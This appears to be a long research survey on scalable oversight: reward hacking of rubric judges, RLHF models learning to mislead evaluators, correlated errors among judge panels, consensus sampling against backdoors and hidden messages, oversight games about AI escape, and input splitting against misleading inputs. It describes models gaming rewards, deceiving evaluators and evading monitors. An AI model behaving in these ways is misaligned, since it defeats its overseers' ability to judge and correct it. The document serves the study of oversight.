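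Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a weaker penalty, the KL divergence, which increases more slowly as outputs become more unusual. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this penalty can fail if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works.

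### What happens in training runs

In 2022 Gao and colleagues showed that when a model trains against a learned reward model, true quality rises, peaks and then falls. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer kind of overseer, a language model that grades each answer against a list of criteria. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The scores it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell by about 22 points from their peak.

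A stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the decline on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4 points.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the judge's mistakes more directly. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, wrongly credited criteria made up only 10.3% of its medical verdicts. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it counts all verdicts rather than only new credits. Still, testing this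 judge only on the untrained model's answers would have given little warning of its later mistakes.

The mix of the judge's mistakes barely changed during training. The most common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. Training mostly produced more of the errors the judge was already making, as the frequency-ratio bound would suggest. With a stronger training judge, the share of new credits the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

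A stronger judge could not make up for a list of criteria that left important things out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such overseers, reports that even after a model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who graded without the list preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

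Optimization doesn't find every error, at least in runs as long as those in *Checking the Checkers*. Researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the model in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

### When the labels are narrow too

These experiments could measure error because they had a stronger judge or a known true reward. For work that nobody can fully check, developers have only human judgments, which are most reliable on easier cases. Training can also make a model's answers harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people approved of more of a model's answers after training, though the answers were barely more correct. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% in one question-answering test and from 31.3% to 45.7% in programming.

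Collecting more opinions does not expose a bias that everyone shares. *JABER* (2026) notes that people who use the same interface, or language models with the same training data, may agree on a wrong label. A quality check that assumes independent judgments then counts their agreement as strong evidence. Experiments can also overstate how well oversight works when evaluators know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and found that such knowledge had probably contributed to them.

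Suppose 20% of inputs are hard, and people mislabel 30% of those in a consistent way. An overseer that reproduces their labels perfectly has a measured error of zero and a true error of 6%. If hard inputs come to make up 80% of its inputs, C is 4 and the true error rises to 24%. The measured error is still zero if the same people label the new inputs. The bound holds for the true error, which nobody has measured.

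Developers could instead leave the hard cases unlabelled. The overseer then learns only from easy ones, and C is infinite for the rest.

### How narrow supervision can generalize

An overseer trained only on easy cases may still judge hard ones well. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than its teacher. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound on the strong model's errors on inputs the teacher never labelled. They call good performance on these inputs "coverage expansion", where coverage means the labelled inputs.

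The proof replaces frequencies with an assumption about which inputs resemble one another. Each input has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. If the student gives the same verdict to an unlabelled input and its neighbours, a mistake on that input is also a mistake on the neighbours. Where the teacher labelled those neighbours correctly, the student's mistakes contradict its training labels and count as training error. A student with little training error therefore can't make many such mistakes.

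This requires enough neighbours of the right kind. In the expansion condition, take any set of unlabelled inputs on which some possible student makes consistent mistakes, provided the set's share of the unlabelled inputs is more than a small threshold t. Its neighbours must make up more than c times that share of the correctly labelled inputs. A matching condition links the student's correct verdicts to wrongly labelled neighbours. Let α be the teacher's error rate, which has to be below one half, d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels, and u the share of unlabelled inputs on which the student's verdict differs from its verdict on some neighbour. If d + u < c(1 − t − α), then

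error on unlabelled inputs ≤ [1 + α/(1 − 2α)] u + max(t, (d − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))).

The bound applies separately to each class of inputs that share a true label. With α = 10%, d = 12%, u = 2%, t = 1% and c = 0.8, the error is at most 8.5%, even though C is infinite. If c is 0.4, the bound rises to 27%.

Lang and colleagues tested the condition on film reviews. Their teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. On reviews the teacher left unlabelled, the bound on the student's error rate was 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones, and the worst error rates over five training runs were 16% and 29%. Finding the set of mistakes with the fewest neighbours is computationally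 intractable, so they estimated c from a sample of trained students. The true c could be lower than this estimate, which would make the true bound higher.

It is unclear whether anyone has checked the condition on the language models that now serve as overseers. Experiments on newer models have measured how well weak-to-strong training works, not whether the condition holds. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) measured how much of the accuracy gap between the weak and strong models the training closed on text classification with unfamiliar inputs. Plain training on the weak model's labels closed 11% of the gap for a pair of Llama models and 30% for a pair of Qwen2.5 models. A method that used three weak teachers closed 75% and 86%.

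Even where the condition holds, it protects better against unfamiliar inputs than against optimization. A more general version of the theorem lets the student fail on a few neighbours of every input, and a system trained against that student would be rewarded for finding those failures. Adversarial training is meant to find them first. Biases that people share can violate the theorem's assumption that the neighbours of a mistake include enough correctly labelled inputs. If people misjudge a whole family of persuasive arguments in the same way, an argument's neighbours are also mislabelled, and a student that copies the mistake fits the labels, so training doesn't correct it.

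## Can several fallible overseers be combined into one reliable overseer?

Suppose a decision relies on ten agents, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad agent is enough to make the decision bad. If the agents fail independently, the probability of a bad decision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If each of the ten is replaced by a group of ten such agents, the probability rises to 63%, and a third layer takes it above 99.99%. Many proposals for scalable oversight have this problem because they depend on amplification, which combines many calls to a weak agent into a slower and more capable one.

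Engineers deal with unreliable computers by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong with probability about 3ε². In 2016 Christiano proposed a similar method for agents that deliberate and called it reliability amplification.

### Voting among three agents

Christiano starts with a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that is ε-close to a benign one. This means that the distribution over policies is within total variation distance ε of a benign distribution, so the probabilities the two assign to any event differ by at most ε. In effect, each new copy of the agent is aligned with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. An aligned copy is benign on every input, so failure depends on which copy is drawn rather than on the input. Inputs on which every copy fails need a different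 remedy.

Three copies discuss the decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Two or more adversaries can get their way, but with ε = 1% this happens only about 0.03% of the time. A lone adversary is present about 2.9% of the time. If the two aligned agents can't tell its proposal from their own, it wins a third of those votes and the overall error is still about 1%. If w is the probability that a lone adversary wins, then

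error ≈ 3εw + 3ε².

The best case is w = 0, where the error falls from ε to order ε². With w = 10%, it falls only to about 0.33%. The 3εw term dominates when ε is small, so each further round reduces the error by a constant factor, as Christiano expects in general.

Keeping w small requires aligned agents to recognise good answers. In ordinary computing this is easy because every working copy produces the same right answer, but an open question can have many good answers. Christiano imagines an agent that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. Three copies will usually give three different answers. If the copies with good answers can't agree, there may be no way to pick out the bad one, and the error rate can't fall below 1%.

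The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A superintelligent adversary might persuade two human-level agents to accept anything, which would make w = 1 and the error about 3ε, three times that of a single agent. Even if they never accept its proposal, it can influence the choice between their own two proposals in favor of one with a flaw too subtle for them to see.

Combining overseers is also harder when a task has several steps, because each agent may have a different plan. A vote for one agent's first step commits the group to a plan that only that agent understands, and if that agent fails later, the others can't take over. The agents need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. The code reviewer avoids most of these difficulties because its verdict is only "accept" or "reject", but an overseer that investigates an incident over several days would not.

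Discussion and voting leave each agent less time for the task itself, so reliability costs some capability. Suppose a round of reliability amplification divides the error rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while a round of capability amplification multiplies the error rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. After a rounds of capability amplification and b rounds of reliability amplification, capability has risen if aΔ′ > bΔ, and the error rate has fallen if b log R > a log R′. Some choice of a and b achieves both exactly when

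Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

If a capability round uses ten agents, R′ is about 10. In the best case above, R is about 33, and a reliability round can lose up to 1.5 times the capability that a capability round gains. With w = 10%, R is only 3, and a reliability round must lose less than half of what a capability round gains. Christiano thought the condition was plausible but not certain.

### When overseers fail together

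The calculation changes if overseers share errors. Suppose all three fail together with probability c, and otherwise each fails independently with probability ε. The majority is then wrong with probability

c + (1 − c)(3ε² − 2ε³) ≈ c + 3ε².

With ε = 1% and c = 0.5%, a majority vote of three overseers is wrong about 0.53% of the time. Each overseer alone is wrong about 1.5% of the time, so voting reduces the error by a factor of less than three. If the three overseers had the same individual error rate but were independent, voting would reduce the error to 0.07%. Adding two more overseers lowers the error only to 0.501%, and no number of them brings it below c. Requiring all three to approve doesn't help either, because they still approve anything that fools them all.

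For a large panel, c is roughly the rate at which every member fails on the same input. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured that rate for 67 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so neither voting among them nor choosing which model to use could have scored above 94.8%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

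Researchers more often report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over pairs. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise figures, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together on only 2.3% of problems. He also proved that pairwise figures can't determine the joint failure rate. For example, suppose three overseers judge the same four inputs. In the first case, each overseer fails alone on one input, and all three fail on the fourth. In the second, each pair fails together on a different input, and nobody fails on the fourth. In both cases, every overseer fails on two inputs and every pair shares exactly one failure, but all three fail together on 25% of inputs in the first case and on none in the second. A majority vote does better in the first case, with one wrong verdict instead of three.

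Pairwise correlations can still show how little a panel adds. In the example with c = 0.5%, the correlation between two overseers' errors is 0.33. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine language models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts an average correlation φ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

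k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

A panel of judges with this correlation is equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes, no matter how many judges it has. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member was more accurate than the panel.

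The right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people were divided on some items, so the judges may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority view. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when the judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. The pattern also appears on questions whose answers are less open to interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

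A company could use only the best overseer, but it would need reliable labels to identify it. It could also calibrate the panel as a whole, as Overman and Bayati do, without assuming that the overseers are independent.

### Does it help to choose different models?

Choosing overseers from different developers may help reduce c. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that those from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. However, more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies and architectures. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

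Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look alike because they are both usually right.

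Similarity matters for oversight because a judge tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

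Diversity may also matter less than accuracy. If two overseers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two overseers each have an error rate of 10%, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both err together from 4.2% to 3.3%, but halving both error rates at ρ = 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared pairs of activation probes on 15 open-weight models. For one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

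Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without labels by giving two overseers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". One of the claims must be false, so if both overseers accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The check would show that the shared error rate is at least 6%, but it would miss the other four cases, in which the overseers reject the true claim and so appear to agree on a right answer. The check is least informative for overseers trained to answer consistently, because almost all their errors are of this undetected kind.

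### Shared errors under training

Optimization can make shared errors more common, because training rewards a model for outputs that the whole panel wrongly scores highly. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained language models against groups of five reward models. In some groups, the reward models differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, while in others they also differed in the seed for pretraining, the long initial stage of training. Both kinds of group did better than a single reward model, and different pretraining seeds helped more. But with both kinds, the language models still exploited errors that all five reward models shared. Models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained for overall summary quality made them too long.

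Whole safety techniques can fail together too. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques on seven conditions that might defeat them. Dung and Mai judge that human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven weaknesses, including early deception by the model and tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform. They judge that debate and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations, share only one weakness, which is that both fail if the model generalizes dangerously from its alignment training. These judgments are based on argument, so they can suggest which techniques to combine but can't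 be used to calculate c.

### Sampling only where models agree

Voting works poorly when the output is a long program or an image, since two harmless models almost never produce the same one. Inspection can also fail, because a model can hide a message in an image so well that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of the image alone can reveal it. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) avoid both problems by comparing how likely each model was to produce a given output.

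Their algorithm takes k models, of which at least s are supposed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which. In each round it picks a model at random, draws an output y from it and calculates the probability that each of the k models gives to y. It then accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities).

If the procedure has accepted no output after R rounds, it abstains. It almost never accepts an output that only one model would produce.

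The proof is short. A round draws y with a probability equal to the average over all k models, so the chance that it draws and accepts y is the average of the s smallest probabilities. That is at most the average over the s safe models, whatever the others do. Adding this up over any set of unsafe outputs, and over R rounds, gives

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of inserting a security hole in response to some prompt. With R = 10, the risk is at most one in 100 billion, even if the third model inserts one every time. The bound holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe", but it only limits the damage from a bad minority and doesn't reduce the safe models' own errors. Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, noted that a jailbreak might succeed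 on current models 5% of the time, and that a bound ten times higher is not very useful. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once. The method is better suited to backdoors, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, where R is the number of rounds. That limit is 35% for R = 10 and 0.5% for R = 50, but raising R from 10 to 50 also multiplies the bound on risk by five. The overlap can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer, so the algorithm might abstain almost every time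 on a long program. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing models to overlap more, but leave most of that problem open. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. After R rejections, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates.

In a small test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned one of those pictures, and with R = 4 it never abstained. The test was easy because the other two sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely.

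Accept-or-reject verdicts overlap far more than programs do, but consensus sampling on verdicts is little better than a majority vote. Suppose two sound code reviewers each independently accept a flawed change with probability 1%, and a corrupt third reviewer always accepts it. A majority vote accepts the change 1.99% of the time, and consensus sampling with many rounds accepts it 1.98% of the time.

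### Approval by k of n checkers

A developer can also keep a single model and check each of its outputs many times. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have n copies of a checker judge each output, with some randomness in their answers. If at least k approve, the system releases the output, and otherwise it generates a new one. An output that each checker approves with probability a passes with probability

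F(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

If a share b of the generator's outputs are bad, and checkers approve bad and good outputs at rates a₀ and a₁, the share of released outputs that are bad is

bF(a₀)/[bF(a₀) + (1 − b)F(a₁)].

Watts and Sokol tried this on a mathematics question, with a user who insisted on a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the user 62% of the time, and checkers approved 21% of its wrong answers and 73% of its right ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 released answers were wrong, close to the 15.5% the formula predicted. In a second test, a chatbot revealed a password in 22% of its replies and in 3.2% of those released, compared with a predicted 2.2%. Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their predictions match the formula only with a threshold of three. With four, the formula predicts 3.7% for the first test and 0.35% for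 the second.

The formula underestimated the password failures partly because it uses an average approval rate. Some bad outputs are more convincing than others, and these are the ones that pass. A second estimate with a separate approval rate for each sampled output predicted 17.2% and 4.2%, a little too high in both tests.

With well-chosen n and k, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending on checkers rises, if the most widely approved of all possible outputs is safe. By the more cautious estimate, the mathematics system could reach one failure in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer. That estimate rests on 100 sampled answers, far too few to show that the most widely approved output is safe. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an unusually persuasive mistake that checkers approve 80% of the time. A sample of 100 would miss it 90% of the time. Since checkers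 approve this mistake more often than they approve right answers, at least 0.26% of released answers would contain it, however many checkers the developer added. The copies of the checker are independent only in their random choices. They share the weakness that makes the mistake persuasive, and this weakness acts as a c that more votes can't remove.

### Overseers in levels

Developers could also stack overseers. A trusted weak model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then become the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* estimates how often such a chain would succeed, using games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it.

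The estimates use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts who wins. An overseer with rating E₁ beats an opponent with rating E₂ with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11. Each model has a general rating, from a website where people compare chatbots, and separate ratings for each role in each game. In the fitted relation, a model's rating in a game stays flat until it has enough general ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between the two roles, so a 400-point gap in general ability may be a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

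| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

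These success rates already assume the best number of levels. To find it, the paper divides the general gap G into n equal steps and multiplies the overseers' chances of winning at each step. In the simplest case, ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability in both roles, and an overseer is A points ahead of an opponent with the same general ability. Then

P(success) = [1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)]⁻ⁿ.

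With G = 400 and A = 400, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and three steps 56%. Each extra step makes the gaps smaller and each game easier for the overseer, but it also adds another chance to fail, as with the ten agents. With A = 0, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Adding steps helps only when the task already favours the overseer.

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The low figure for Backdoor Code partly reflects programming skill. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. All four figures are extrapolations to a 400-point gap, since the models tested, from GPT-4o down to a small Llama model, span only 274 points of general ability.

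Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent. Shared errors, which make a vote much less reliable, would make a chain more reliable. If two levels each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when they fail independently and 90% when they always fail together. But errors could also build up from level to level if each model picks up a flaw from its overseer that is too small to count as a loss in any single game.

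## Can breaking inputs into small pieces remove the ones that mislead an overseer?

Voting can't correct an error that every copy of an overseer makes. For example, a comment in a flawed change might persuade every copy of the code reviewer that the change is harmless. Such failures depend on the input and not on which copy answers. In 2016 Christiano described the problem of addressing them, called security amplification, as a companion to reliability amplification.

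The task is to combine many calls to an overseer into a slower overseer that is much harder to mislead. Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find a misleading input, since an input that nobody can find does no harm in practice. Developers would train a fast model to imitate the slow overseer, then repeat the process. If finding a misleading input takes a million attempts at first and each round multiplies that by 1,000, four rounds raise it to 10¹⁸. Training can add new weaknesses, which need a separate remedy. The method also has to work when nobody knows which inputs are misleading, because the attacker may be smarter than the overseer.

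### Meta-execution

In meta-execution, a method proposed by Christiano, no agent sees the whole input. Each agent sees a message, a short text with pointers to other messages or agents. The agent can open a pointer, create a new agent, ask an agent a question, or reply and finish.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a long supply contract lets the supplier raise prices on its own. Clause 12 ties the price to "the Index", and clause 31 defines the Index as a figure that the supplier publishes. The work might go like this:

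1. An agent receives the message "Does P let the supplier raise prices on its own?", where P points to the contract. Without opening P, it asks a new agent what P says about prices.
2. The new agent opens P and sees only "a contract with the list of clauses Q". It gives each clause's pointer to a separate agent and asks whether that clause sets a price.
3. The agent responsible for clause 12 has others read it phrase by phrase. From their replies it writes "the price follows R", where R points to the term "the Index".
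4. The original agent asks who controls R. Other agents find the definition in clause 31 and reply "the supplier publishes R".
5. The original agent puts the two short replies together and answers yes.

No agent reads clauses 12 and 31 together. Asking an agent a question creates a new copy that remembers the exchange and leaves the old copy unchanged, so a fresh copy is always available. Every operation uses part of a fixed budget, which agents divide among the questions they ask.

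If the contract contained a paragraph that would mislead any reader, the agents would see it only in fragments or in other agents' paraphrases. Christiano imagines an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, that agent might see only "the claim that x lacks property y". Agents can also vary their wording at random so that an attacker can't count on the phrase turning up, though this wouldn't help if the trigger were as common as "one more".

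A misleading argument is harder to guard against, because at some point the agents have to evaluate it. They could check each step separately, asking whether x follows from a and b without opening all three. A wrong argument might still persuade them at every level of detail, but Christiano found it hard to think of one and wasn't sure that accepting it would count as a failure. He later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

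### Two thresholds

In 2018 Christiano gave a more general argument for splitting. Suppose every question has a complexity k. Let k₀ be the complexity of the hardest questions that agents have to answer without splitting them further, and let kₐ be the complexity of the simplest question that misleads an agent. If

k₀ < kₐ,

agents can keep splitting every question until all the pieces are below kₐ, and none of them ever sees a misleading one. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual.

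Christiano tentatively defined complexity by rarity. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a person choosing questions at random, by any method not meant to do harm, would choose Q. Then

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q).

Half the time, the person picks a question at random and then picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion Q′ therefore has probability

μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) × Σ μ(Qᵢ),

where the sum runs over every question Qᵢ that leads to Q′. This makes Q′ simpler than its parent Q whenever Q contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum. With N = 16, the limit is 1/32, so the subquestion has to lose about five bits of information about where it came from. "Who publishes the Index?" could come from thousands of contracts and passes easily. A subquestion that repeats most of one contract's wording would fail. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone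 to find a better one.

Searching for misleading questions would provide evidence about kₐ. Christiano estimated that ten people could test about two million random questions a year, and that a little deliberate selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often. A test equivalent to 100 million (10⁸) random questions therefore seemed feasible. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same about 10³⁰. Finding no attacks would still leave some doubt, because a random sample of 100 million questions has a 37% chance of missing a particular attack whose probability is one in 100 million.

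We could get evidence about k₀ by giving agents only very simple questions and seeing whether they can still do difficult work together. Christiano calls a set of agents universal if enough copies, organized in this way, can become arbitrarily capable. Inputs can always be split into smaller pieces, but if the agents aren't universal, the group gets stuck on hard problems.

### Inputs short enough to check

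In low-bandwidth oversight, every input an agent accepts, including replies to its own questions, comes from a fixed, finite set. Developers could then test or train the agent on every possible input, which would give a worst-case guarantee for each call. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person might spend between 15 minutes and a day on an input of any kind.

The difficulty is that the number of inputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of V words, there are Vᴸ strings of L words. For V = 10,000, a computer that could test a million inputs a second would need the following times:

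| Words seen at once | Possible inputs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds |
| 3 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 4 | 10¹⁶ | 317 years |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |
| 7 | 10²⁸ | 300 trillion years |

Someone would also have to supply the right answers. Ordinary English is more predictable than random strings, so a set of 10⁸ inputs could contain most typical passages of about ten words, and a set of 10³⁰ could contain most of those of about 38 words. But the agent would have to refuse all other text, or an attacker could use unusual wording.

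An agent that can receive only finitely many inputs could in principle be replaced by a lookup table. So if a table of 100 million entries couldn't review a contract, even with repeated use, a person restricted to the same inputs couldn't either. A person who sees two words at a time needs 15,000 looks just to read a 30,000-word contract once.

### Knowledge that can't be split

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, pointed out that some skills can only be applied to whole inputs. A translator can turn a French sentence into English without being able to explain how, so agents who each see two words can't use that skill. Christiano accepted this loss and wrote that, after enough splitting, the agents might know no French at all and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He hoped they could learn to use outside sources, including human translators, and weigh the risk that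 those sources would mislead them.

Dai replied that the same problem affects understanding what people want. Much of what a person knows about ambiguity, or about helping someone while leaving them in control, is just as hard to put into words. Agents working with fragments would take instructions too literally. To learn better from outside experts, they would have to show those experts either large inputs, which might mislead them, or small ones, which would leave out the knowledge they needed.

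Christiano distinguished mistakes from attempts to escape correction. An AI system told to make money might hack a bank because it didn't realize its user would object. He considered that a failure of competence, which a system could outgrow as it became more capable, as long as it never tried to stop people from correcting it. This distinction is less reassuring for an overseer, whose job is to recognize what people would object to. A contract reviewer that didn't understand "reasonable efforts" could fail without any bad intent.

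Splitting the overseer's own safety assessment can also leave subquestions on which experts disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Splitting still helps if each subquestion is easier to judge than the whole, but shared uncertainty makes the answers hard to combine.

### Good parts and a bad whole

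The group could go wrong even if no agent ever saw a misleading input. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this objection in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky compared the group to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese. Well-meaning agents might carry out a plan that none of them understood, so their good intentions would have no effect on it. He doubted that agents who each had a day to learn algebra could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly running a program smarter than themselves.

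Christiano agreed that good agents could carry out harmful optimization in this way. He claimed that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, so a group could stay aligned if neither its members nor the way they were combined introduced such pressures. A group could introduce one by accident if it asked "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?", because it would then be searching for the best behaviour based on a possibly wrong answer to the first question. Christiano thought much of the remaining disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be split, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

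### Errors that splitting adds

Splitting can also introduce errors when nobody is trying to mislead the overseer. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, write the share of the ideal score that a divided system keeps as a product:

ρ = ρ(task) × ρ(combining) × ρ(local work).

The task term falls when the pieces can't carry information needed for the answer. Another term falls when the system combines good partial answers badly, and the third falls when it makes mistakes within a piece. If each term is 0.9, the system keeps 73% of the ideal score (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

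In one example, agents split a long list to find its second-smallest number. Suppose one agent has 1, 2 and 9 and another has 5, 7 and 8. If each returns its second-smallest number, the results are 2 and 7, and the second-smallest of those is 7, but the correct answer is 2. The agents need to return their two smallest numbers, which isn't obvious from the original question alone.

Xu and colleagues tested splitting on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Splitting helped with finding numbers, summarizing and two kinds of question answering, because models grew less accurate as their inputs got longer. It made little difference when models had to look up a stored value. It failed when they had to identify an unnamed character in a dialogue from clues scattered through the text. Splitting could also fail on contracts that define terms in distant clauses if the agents didn't know which definitions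 to look for.

Combining the answers can be more reliable if language models don't do it. In *FormalJudge* (2026), models answer yes-or-no questions about an agent's behaviour, each from only the relevant part of the record. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, handles the logic that combines the answers. Errors can still occur in the individual answers and in the choice of questions.

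### Judging an argument one step at a time

William Saunders and four colleagues at the research nonprofit Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. This method is called factored evaluation. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined them. Each judge estimated how likely their step was to be valid, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

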